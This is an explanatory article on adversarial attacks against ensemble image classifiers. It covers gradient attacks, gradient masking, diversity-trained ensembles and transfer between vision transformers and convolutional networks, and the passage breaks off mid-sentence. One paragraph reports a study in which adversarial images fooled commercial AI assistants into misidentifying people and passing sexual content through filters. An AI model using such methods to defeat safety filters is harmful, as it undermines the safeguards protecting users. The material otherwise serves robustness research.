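# Attacks on ensemble defences using self-attention gradients: whether combining diverse models makes image classifiers robust

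## What an ensemble defence is and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make the program misclassify a picture by altering it so slightly that a person hardly notices. An ensemble defence is meant to make this harder by using several classifiers, called members, and a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. Its designers hope that a picture altered to fool one member will not fool the others. This raises the question of whether combining two classifiers that fail on different altered images gives protection.

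In an early test, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that an ensemble of twelve networks trained to read handwritten digits gave little protection. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool it as a whole, and 87.9% of images altered to fool only one member. The networks had the same design and task, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Many later ensemble defences are designed to have members that differ more.

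### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). For images it usually caps how far any single pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is the original and x′ the altered image, the attacker must keep

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

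Digital pictures normally store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the common budget of 0.031 allows each value to change by about eight levels. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) use that budget in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour pictures in 10 and 100 categories. They allow 0.062 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

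Real attackers need not respect such a limit, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They defend the limit because it makes claims about robustness testable, and because a defence that fails against changes this small will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A white-box attacker knows every member's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Carlini and colleagues treat this attacker as the standard case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender should not rely on keeping the design secret. Small secrets are acceptable if the defender can replace them easily and nobody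 can work them out by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, so an ensemble that picks a member at random may keep its draws secret.

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, sort these attackers by what is available to them. Some send queries and get back a probability for every category, while others get only the final label. Another group trains a substitute model, attacks it with white-box methods, and submits the resulting images to the real defence. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It also recognises gray-box attackers, who might, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

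Attacks developed on substitute models can work well. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing algorithms to alter images to fool several public image-and-text models at once. They then showed the images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests on misidentifying people and on getting sexual content past filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six assistants. In this experiment the attacker used the ensemble, and benefited from images that fool many models at once.

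### Attacks that follow the gradient

A classifier's loss, L(x, y), measures how far its output for image x is from the correct label y. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, because it contains the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

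The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget, ε. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within the budget could raise it more. The effect is large because images have many pixels. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, the change shifts the output by εmn, and n is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

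Real losses curve, so one big step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

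Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 such points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

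Two refinements are common in tests of ensembles. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM), which steps along a running total of past gradients. This steadies the direction and yields images that fool other models more often. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.

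The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model or defence still classifies correctly. It depends on both the model and the attack. Mahmood and colleagues tested a large network on CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy was 85.2% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD with the same budget. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

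### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The network in that example was a Big Transfer model (BiT), a large convolutional network trained first on a very large image collection and then adjusted to a smaller one. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring pixels, and the next layer does the same with the results, so later layers cover increasingly wide areas of the picture.

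A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model ViT-L-16 has patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 196 of them for a picture of 224 by 224, and 24 layers. Every layer contains several attention heads. For each patch, a head computes a set of weights over all the patches and mixes their contents in those proportions. A head in the first layer can thus combine opposite corners of the picture, which a small filter cannot do. (Multiplying the attention matrices across layers gives a map of each patch's influence, the attention roll-out that the Self-Attention Gradient Attack uses.)

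Despite their differences, both designs let a white-box attacker compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. Filters, attention weights and the final loss consist of sums, products, exponentials and a few other functions that have a slope almost everywhere, and cutting an image into patches only rearranges its pixels, so the chain rule can be applied through every layer. Gradients are harder to compute for spiking neural networks (SNNs) because their units send binary pulses, and a switch between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Anyone who wants a gradient has to replace the switch with a smooth function.

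### How far an attack on one model carries to another

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made against one model that also fool another. Mahmood and colleagues take m images that both classifiers, Cᵢ and Cⱼ, label correctly, run an attack A on Cᵢ, and count the errors of Cⱼ:

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j\big(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)\big) \neq y_k\,\big].$$

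The bracket is 1 when Cⱼ is wrong and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by the number of attacked images, including any on which the attack failed against Cᵢ, but this makes little difference when the attack nearly always fools Cᵢ. The rate from i to j may differ a good deal from the rate from j to i. Low rates between transformers and convolutional networks made such pairs look promising as defences.

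### Rules for combining the members

With averaged outputs, the defence takes the mean of the members' probabilities, or of their logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and returns the category with the highest mean. An attacker can therefore succeed without fooling every member. Suppose that, for an altered image of a cat, one member gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the other gives "cat" 5% and "dog" 95%. The mean for "dog" is 67.5%, so the ensemble returns "dog" even though the first member is right. The mean is also differentiable, so PGD can attack the whole ensemble as one larger network. Dong and colleagues compared attacks that merge several models at the logits, probabilities or losses, and found merging at the logits the most effective.

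A majority vote returns the label that more than half the members choose. An attacker has to fool at least half of them, or two in an ensemble of three, to prevent a correct answer. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) counts a vote without a majority as an error and contrasts this with plurality voting, where the most common label wins even if it falls short of half. If three of five members err but each picks a different wrong label, the two correct votes still win under plurality voting. Voting is harder to attack with gradients because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no votes, so the attacker has to use the members' individual losses instead. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) therefore develops new white-box attacks for voting before making any claim about robustness.

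Consensus with rejection is stricter, because the defence returns a label only if all members agree and otherwise flags the input as suspect. To get a wrong label returned, an attack must make every member give the same wrong label. Models that get the same image wrong often do agree on the label. Goodfellow and colleagues found that two quite different digit classifiers gave the same wrong label to 84.6% of the images that both got wrong. For another pair the figure was 54.3%. A targeted attack can also push all members towards one chosen label. The drawback of the rule is that the ensemble also rejects many ordinary images because its members disagree about them.

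Under random selection, a randomly drawn member answers each input. The expected performance equals the members' average, so *ATHENA* (2020), a framework for building a defence out of many weak ones, uses random selection only as a baseline. Mahmood and colleagues nevertheless choose it for their ensembles. Consensus rejects too many clean images for their purposes, and they consider majority voting weak because an attacker need not fool every member, so each added member helps less. An attacker cannot predict the draw but can raise the expected loss over all draws. With two equally likely members, the attacker follows the mean of their gradients. This mean is the simplest case of a blended gradient, which is a weighted sum of the members' loss gradients.

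### Average success and joint success

When the defence picks a member uniformly at random, the attacker's expected success is the average success rate, which is 100 per cent minus the members' mean robust accuracy. Another measure, the joint success rate, is the share of adversarial examples that fool every member at once. Testers usually start from images that all members label correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.

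The two rates can be far apart. Take ten images, two members A and B, and two attacks:

| | Images that fool A | Images that fool B | Average success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered attack | 1–5 | 6–10 | 50% | 0% |
| Overlapping attack | 1–5 | 1–5 | 50% | 50% |

Against random selection, both attacks should succeed on five images out of ten. Under consensus with rejection, the defence rejects all ten images in the scattered attack, while the overlapping attack succeeds on up to five, depending on whether the wrong labels match. If the attacker may resubmit an image and the defence draws a new member each time, every image in the scattered attack eventually succeeds (with a seven in eight chance of doing so within three tries), but images 6 to 10 in the overlapping attack never do. A single success figure for an ensemble is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which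 rate it is and which rule the defence applies.

### Misleading gradients and adaptive attacks

A gradient attack can fail even when many adversarial examples exist within the budget, because the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look robust when it isn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of those defences contained steps without a usable gradient, so the attackers replaced these with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

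Gradient masking can be unintentional. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein show this on a CIFAR-10 model against which PGD was nearly useless. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made the attack work far better, even though this changes none of the predicted labels. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same kind of zero gradients in ordinary trained networks that classify marks on ballots.

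Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, an unlimited budget does not bring complete success, random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, and a larger budget does not help the attacker. The list is useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing it proves little, because some masked defences do not show these signs. Carlini and colleagues hold that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, since a white-box attacker can in principle do everything a black-box attacker can. *Beware the Black-Box* still asks for both kinds of test, because masking can make a white-box test that only follows gradients miss examples that queries would find. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports such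 a case, in which a defence that compresses images before classifying them did well against attacks on its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and against gradients from a stand-in model.

For these reasons a defence has to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, including an ensemble trained for diversity. Nearly all the defences' designers had already run attacks they considered adaptive, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein built an automatic set of four attacks, and nearly all of the more than 50 models they tested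 had lower robust accuracy under it than had been published, but they present it as a minimum test that any new defence should pass.

The easiest mistake in testing an ensemble is to attack one member and average the success rates across all members. This can overstate robustness, because a white-box attacker has every member's gradients. Mahmood and colleagues give an example with two ImageNet models. An attack on the transformer fools it every time, and the same images fool the convolutional partner 26.3% of the time. If the ensemble picks between the two at random, the average success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2 = 63.15%. Adding the partner therefore seems to raise robust accuracy from zero to 36.85%, but the attack never used the partner's gradients.

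## Ensembles trained to make their members disagree

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups built ensembles from networks of the same or similar design and tried to make the members fail on different images. Most changed the training objective so that the networks learned both to be accurate and to differ from one another. An earlier study of simpler combinations had given some reason to doubt that this would work.

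### Combining weak defences

By 2017 attackers had broken many individual defences, so researchers asked whether several weak defences might add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations with adaptive white-box attacks. They searched for the smallest change that defeated each defence, rather than fixing a budget. They measured the change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If a combination is much stronger than its parts, the attacker should need a much larger change to defeat it than to defeat any one part.

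| Defence | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much. On the digits, the attacker had to change the picture 23% more to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination took a smaller change than colour reduction alone. This probably reflects how well each search went, since a picture that passes the combined test will usually also fool the colour-reduced classifier.

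The second defence combines one network that classifies all ten digits with 20 specialists that each handle a subset of them. The attack picked a target digit at random, added up the losses of every network that could output it, and made all of those networks agree on it. This took 81% more change to the image than fooling a single network. Part of the increase may come from the choice of target, because the average change fell from 2.50 to 1.86 when the target was a digit that networks often confuse with the original.

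The last combination rejects a picture if any of three independently designed detectors flags it. Beating all three took only about 60% more change than fooling an undefended network. According to He and colleagues, so little extra change was needed because attacks transfer between detectors. Examples made against one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The attack on all three worked even though some pairs shared only about a fifth of their failures in this test.

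### Rewarding disagreement about the wrong labels

Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn similar features, which helps attacks transfer between them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains all members together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels. It does not reward disagreement about the correct label because that would reduce accuracy.

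For each training picture, ADP takes every member's list of probabilities, removes the entry for the correct label and scales the rest to length one. These lists form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

$$D = \det(M^\top M).$$

The determinant equals the squared volume that the lists span. With two members it is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if the members put probability on entirely different wrong labels. Training then minimises

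$$\sum_{k} L_k \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log D ,$$

where L_k is the usual loss of member k, F̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities, and H is the entropy, which grows as the probabilities spread out more evenly.

The entropy term is necessary because the usual loss pushes each member to put all its probability on the correct label. D does not counteract this, because its scaling removes information about the total probability given to the wrong labels. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution is the same as with no diversity term. With both terms, three members shown a picture of a dog might ideally each give "dog" 70%, while one splits the rest among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and the last among bird, deer and horse. An altered picture that pushes one member towards "cat" should then be less likely to push the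 others the same way.

The tests averaged the outputs of three ResNet-20 networks, which are convolutional networks with 20 layers. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, robust accuracy under PGD was 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble and 48.4% with ADP. At 0.02, the figures were 6.6% and 30.4%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, from 11.7% to 18.3% at 0.01. On unattacked images, the individual members made more errors with ADP, but the error rate of the CIFAR-10 ensemble fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%.

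In the same experiments, training with the entropy term alone already gave 43.2% robust accuracy at 0.01, so about four fifths of the gain did not require the term that rewards diversity. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term constrains only the mean and that members trained this way also became more diverse. That may be so, but it is still unclear how much of the gain came from diversity.

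### How longer attacks broke ADP

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's objective that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary gradient attacks to work. They were suspicious of the published figures because ADP appeared to rival adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. They compared ADP's 30.4% with adversarial training's 27.8%, but those numbers come from different attacks. Under PGD at a budget of 0.02, ADP scored 30.4% and adversarial training 32.8%. Without PGD's random start, the scores were 31.0% and 27.8%. It was also odd that the random start made the attack weaker against adversarial training.

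The likely cause was the length of the attacks. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original picture, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in ten such steps only if every step moves it the same way, so the attack has no room to correct a wrong turn. Tramèr and colleagues took the released networks and changed the settings one at a time, at a budget of 0.01:

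| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.001 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding the Brendel–Bethge attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts with a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. The budget of 0.01 is less than a third of the usual 0.031 for CIFAR-10, so ADP had no robustness even against very small changes.

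Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, object that the Brendel–Bethge attack in this test started from images altered by up to 0.15, which they consider far beyond what ADP was built to withstand. The objection does not seem strong, because only the final image has to stay within the perturbation budget. It also concerns only the last few percentage points of the drop in robust accuracy, since PGD had already reduced it to 7%.

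Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles in the same study. In Verma and Swami's 2019 design, each member answers a different yes-or-no question about the category, and the ensemble returns the label that best fits the pattern of answers. Verma and Swami had reported 57% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by removing a numerically unstable chain of functions that had spoiled the gradients, then targeting each wrong label in turn from several starting points. EMPIR, from 2020, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Running 100 steps of PGD on the networks' averaged probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same perturbation size, even though EMPIR votes rather than averages.

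In tests reported in *Beware the Black-Box*, ADP gave little or no extra protection against attackers without access to the gradients. Mahmood and colleagues trained three larger networks with ADP and attacked them through a substitute model. When the substitute learned from the original training pictures and labels, a momentum attack left ADP with 38.5% robust accuracy and a single undefended network with 38.4%. When the attacker instead had a quarter of the training pictures and labelled them by querying the defence, ADP's robust accuracy was 18.5 percentage points lower than the undefended network's. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, ADP made almost no difference. The researchers could not explain why it did worse on CIFAR-10, where its ordinary accuracy was slightly higher.

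### Turning the gradients apart

ADP changes the members' outputs on training pictures, which affects their gradients only indirectly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, act on the gradients themselves. If two members' loss gradients point in similar directions, a change that raises one loss will probably raise the other. Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For N members, training minimises

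$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L_i \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big).$$

The second part is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine among all pairs, so it mostly pushes apart the two most similar members. The networks' usual activation function outputs zero for every negative input, which fills the gradients with zeros and stalls the training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi use a version with a small slope for negative inputs. They also add random noise to some training pictures, because the gradients need to differ around each picture as well as at the picture itself.

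They claim protection only against black-box attackers. In the tests, the attacker knew the training data and the architecture, trained a separate ensemble of five networks, and transferred adversarial examples from it. On CIFAR-10, with five ResNet-20 networks per ensemble and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most effective of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% robust accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. At 0.09, robust accuracy was 3.2% and 11.7%. Diversity training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. In an ensemble that mixed several convolutional designs, it raised robust accuracy at 0.03 by less, from 10.6% to 42.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.5 points.

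These are large gains against transferred examples, but we cannot infer from them how well the ensemble holds up when the attacker follows the gradients of all five members. For this reason, Bui and colleagues consider the method still vulnerable to white-box attacks.

DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets each member's weaknesses more concretely. It slightly alters a picture until one member's internal features for it match those for a picture from another category, then trains the other members to give the altered picture its correct label. Each member learns to ignore the patterns that cause the other members to misclassify pictures. Yang and colleagues, too, focused mainly on transferred attacks, against which DVERGE did better than earlier ensembles.

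### What disagreement is worth to a linear ensemble

Two linear classifiers show why low transfer can coexist with weak protection. Suppose both label a picture correctly with the same margin m. Let g₁ and g₂ be their loss gradients, scaled to length one, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them. A change δ lowers the margin of classifier i by gᵢ·δ, so the attacker fools that classifier once gᵢ·δ reaches m. The shortest change that fools the first classifier has length m and points along g₁.

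To fool both, the attacker needs g₁·δ ≥ m and g₂·δ ≥ m. Adding these conditions gives (g₁ + g₂)·δ ≥ 2m. The left side can be no larger than the length of g₁ + g₂, which is √(2 + 2r), times the length of δ. Therefore

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt{2+2r}} \;=\; m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}} .$$

The change δ = m(g₁ + g₂)/(1 + r) has exactly this length and fools both classifiers, so it is the shortest change that does so.

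| Cosine r between the gradients | Change needed to fool both, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 3.16 |

The most important row is r = 0, where an attacker who follows g₁ never changes the second classifier's margin, however large the change to the picture. The transfer rate between the two classifiers is therefore zero in both directions. By the usual test this pair is perfectly diverse, yet an attacker who follows the sum of the gradients fools both with a change only 41% longer than fooling one requires. An ensemble that averages the two scores gains the same 41%, because the shortest change that brings the average margin to zero is the same δ.

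Adding members helps, but slowly. If the gradients of N classifiers all have cosine r with one another, the factor is √(N / (1 + (N − 1)r)), which is 2.24 for five perpendicular gradients. The average cosine between N gradients cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five members, so only a pair can reach the value of −1 that Kariyappa and Qureshi describe as ideal.

Even for a pair, a strongly negative cosine conflicts with accuracy. Both classifiers have to change their answer when a picture of a cat turns into a picture of a dog, so the direction of that change must lower both margins. If that direction has a cosine of at least c with each gradient, an attacker can fool both classifiers by moving a distance of m/c along it, so the factor cannot exceed 1/c. A factor of 3.16 therefore requires at least one classifier to respond only weakly (with a cosine of about 0.32 or less) to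 the change it is supposed to detect.

### Where the linear picture stops holding

The formula measures the change to the image by its Euclidean length, whereas most tests of ensembles cap the change to each pixel value. Under such a cap, the cosine alone does not determine how much harder it is to fool both classifiers than to fool one. If one classifier uses only the left half of the picture and the other only the right half, their gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can change both halves by the maximum amount at once, so fooling both requires no higher a cap than fooling one. If the gradients are instead spread over all the pixels like independent random numbers, the cap must again be about 1.41 times as high.

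Unequal margins also weaken the result. If the second classifier has a much larger margin and r is positive, the change that fools it may also fool the first, and the ensemble is then no more robust than the second classifier alone.

Real networks differ mainly in their curvature, which means that their gradients turn as the image changes. Two gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may line up a few steps later, and an attack that recomputes them can exploit this. There are also many wrong labels, each with its own boundary, and the attacker needs to reach only one of them. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues addressed curvature in TRS, a method published in 2021. They found that perpendicular gradients are not enough to keep transfer low and that the members' losses must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. TRS therefore adds a smoothness term to the one that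 turns the gradients apart. In the linear analysis, though, smoothness only makes the formula more accurate, and a smooth pair with perpendicular gradients still gains a factor of about 1.41.

### Whether stronger diversity would be enough

A defender could reply that ADP and similar methods produced only mild diversity, and that the factor grows quickly once r is well below zero. Bui and colleagues ran the best available test of this idea, comparing ensembles with different mixtures of diversity and individual strength.

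In their own method, each member learns to classify adversarial examples made against itself. On examples made against its partner, it learns to give the correct label if it already tends to do so, and otherwise to spread its probability evenly across the classes, so that it does not outweigh the partner in the average. They compared this method with ADP on CIFAR-10, using two-member ensembles and a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. All the networks also had adversarial training, so these ensembles are stronger than the one whose accuracy fell to 0%.

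| | ADP | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' accuracy under direct attack (mean) | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Members' accuracy on examples made against the partner (mean) | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Ensemble's accuracy under attack | 42.9% | 45.5% |

Attacks carried over a little less between ADP's members, but the ensemble was less robust because each member was easier to fool directly. Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand them individually. They report a much larger difference in transfer than the table suggests, because their measure subtracts a member's accuracy under direct attack from its partner's accuracy on the same images, so it rises when the members are weak. The comparison also covers only two methods, with a gap of 2.6 points between them. Still, it fits the linear result, where diversity multiplies the margin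 m, so if m is tiny, 1.41 or even 3.16 times m is still small.

Bui and colleagues got similar results on a small convolutional network with a harder test, Croce and Hein's automatic set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was 25.1% for a single adversarially trained network, 24.4% for a pair trained with both adversarial training and ADP, and 29.9% for a pair trained with their own method. The test used 1,000 pictures, so the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Ensembles of three adversarially trained networks reached 28.1% with ADP and 25.5% without it, so ADP may help once the members are robust.

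There is also a limit that comes from the arithmetic of averages. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study attackers who use ensembles to produce adversarial examples, but the identity they build on holds for any set of predictions. If f is a member's prediction, f̄ the mean over all members and y the correct value, then for squared error

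$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]}_{\text{average member loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{loss of the mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

A defender who averages the members' outputs wants the mean prediction to have a small loss. For a given average member loss, more disagreement makes the loss of the mean smaller. Suppose the correct value is 1 and, on an altered picture, one member predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their squared-error losses are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. The mean prediction is 0.5, and its loss is only 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the two predictions. If both members predicted 0.36, their average loss would still be about 0.41, but with no variance the loss of the mean would be the same.

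The benefit depends on holding the average member loss fixed, which an attacker has no reason to do. If a different change brings both members down to 0.1, the average loss rises to 0.81 and the disagreement disappears. Diversity training can create disagreement on the training pictures, but a white-box attacker looks for inputs where the members stop disagreeing. Training can also make the members worse while increasing their disagreement, as ADP did on unaltered pictures, and then the average loss rises along with the variance. With random selection, disagreement has no benefit because the expected loss is the average member loss.

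Yao and colleagues call this a trade-off between vulnerability and diversity and measured both during attacks. They trained 54 small networks on each of several image datasets, varying the architecture, the training images and the strength of regularisation, and ran 20 steps of a momentum attack on ensembles of these networks. The variance was roughly a tenth of the loss, and about a hundredth as they added more models on CIFAR-10, so the networks mostly failed together under a joint attack. But none was trained to disagree, and all were fully connected or convolutional, so the measurements don't show whether networks that process an image in very different ways would fail together as easily.

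## How far attacks carry over between different kinds of model

The ensembles trained to disagree mostly combined convolutional networks. Vision transformers gave defenders a second kind of model that was about as accurate and processed images very differently. In 2021 Mahmood and colleagues measured how often attacks on one kind fool the other. The low rates they found are the main evidence that a mixed ensemble might be safe.

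### The 2021 transfer study

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons used eight models: three vision transformers, a hybrid of transformer and convolutional network, two BiT models, and two ResNets of a smaller and older convolutional design. The ImageNet comparison used three transformers, two BiT models and two ResNets. The transformers and BiT models, but not the ResNets, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large photograph collection.

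Direct attacks with Auto-PGD reduced the robust accuracy of every one of these models to 0.0% on all three datasets, even for a transformer that correctly labels 99.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Any robustness in a mixed ensemble would therefore have to come from the differences between its members.

For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both label correctly. They attacked one model with FGSM, PGD and MIM, at their usual budgets of 0.031 and 0.062, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates to the other model. PGD and MIM took only ten steps, because longer attacks can adapt too closely to the attacked model. Four of the CIFAR-10 results give an idea of the range:

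| Model attacked | Model tested | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-50x1 | ViT-L-16 | 5.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | BiT-50x1 | 42.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-B-16 | 78.4% |
| A second ViT-L-16, trained separately | ViT-L-16 | 89.6% |

BiT-50x1 is the smaller BiT model, and ViT-B-16 has half as many layers as ViT-L-16. Averaging the CIFAR-10 rates over all pairs of different models, without the hybrid, gives the pattern by family:

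| Family attacked | Transformers tested | BiT models tested | ResNets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 73% | 50% | 16% |
| BiT models | 11% | 64% | 8% |
| ResNets | 7% | 17% | 85% |

Attacks carry over best between models of the same family. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same with one-step attacks, and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports low transfer between families.

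It is less clear that the difference between attention and convolution is responsible. BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet attacks on BiT models fooled the ResNets only 8% of the time, while attacks on transformers fooled the BiT models 50% of the time. Shared training data may be part of the reason. On ImageNet, where the ResNets were trained on the same photographs as the other models, attacks on transformers fooled the ResNets 37% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the BiT models. This evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different ResNets.

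Image size also seems to matter. Two of the ImageNet transformers share a design, but one takes pictures 224 pixels wide and the other 512. Attacks on the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time, about as often as attacks on the 224-pixel version fooled a ResNet (43.7%). An altered picture must be resized between the two transformers, which probably blurs some of the alteration. In another exception, which Mahmood and colleagues point out, the two BiT models on ImageNet fooled each other only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time. Transfer rates can therefore be low even between models that work in similar ways.

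### Why the rates differ by direction

On CIFAR-10, attacks on transformers fooled BiT models nearly five times as often as the reverse. Mahmood and colleagues explain low transfer in general by the shape of the models' decision regions, the sets of images to which a model gives the same label. To draw these regions they start from one image I and compute

$$I' = I + x\,g + y\,r ,$$

where g is the model's loss gradient and r is random noise perpendicular to it. They then colour each point (x, y) by the label that the model gives to I′. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correct label covers only a small patch around the original image. For the transformers it extends far along the axis of random noise. Because the charts look so different from family to family, Mahmood and colleagues conjecture that transformers do not in practice learn to behave like convolutional networks, although an attention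 layer can in principle carry out a convolution.

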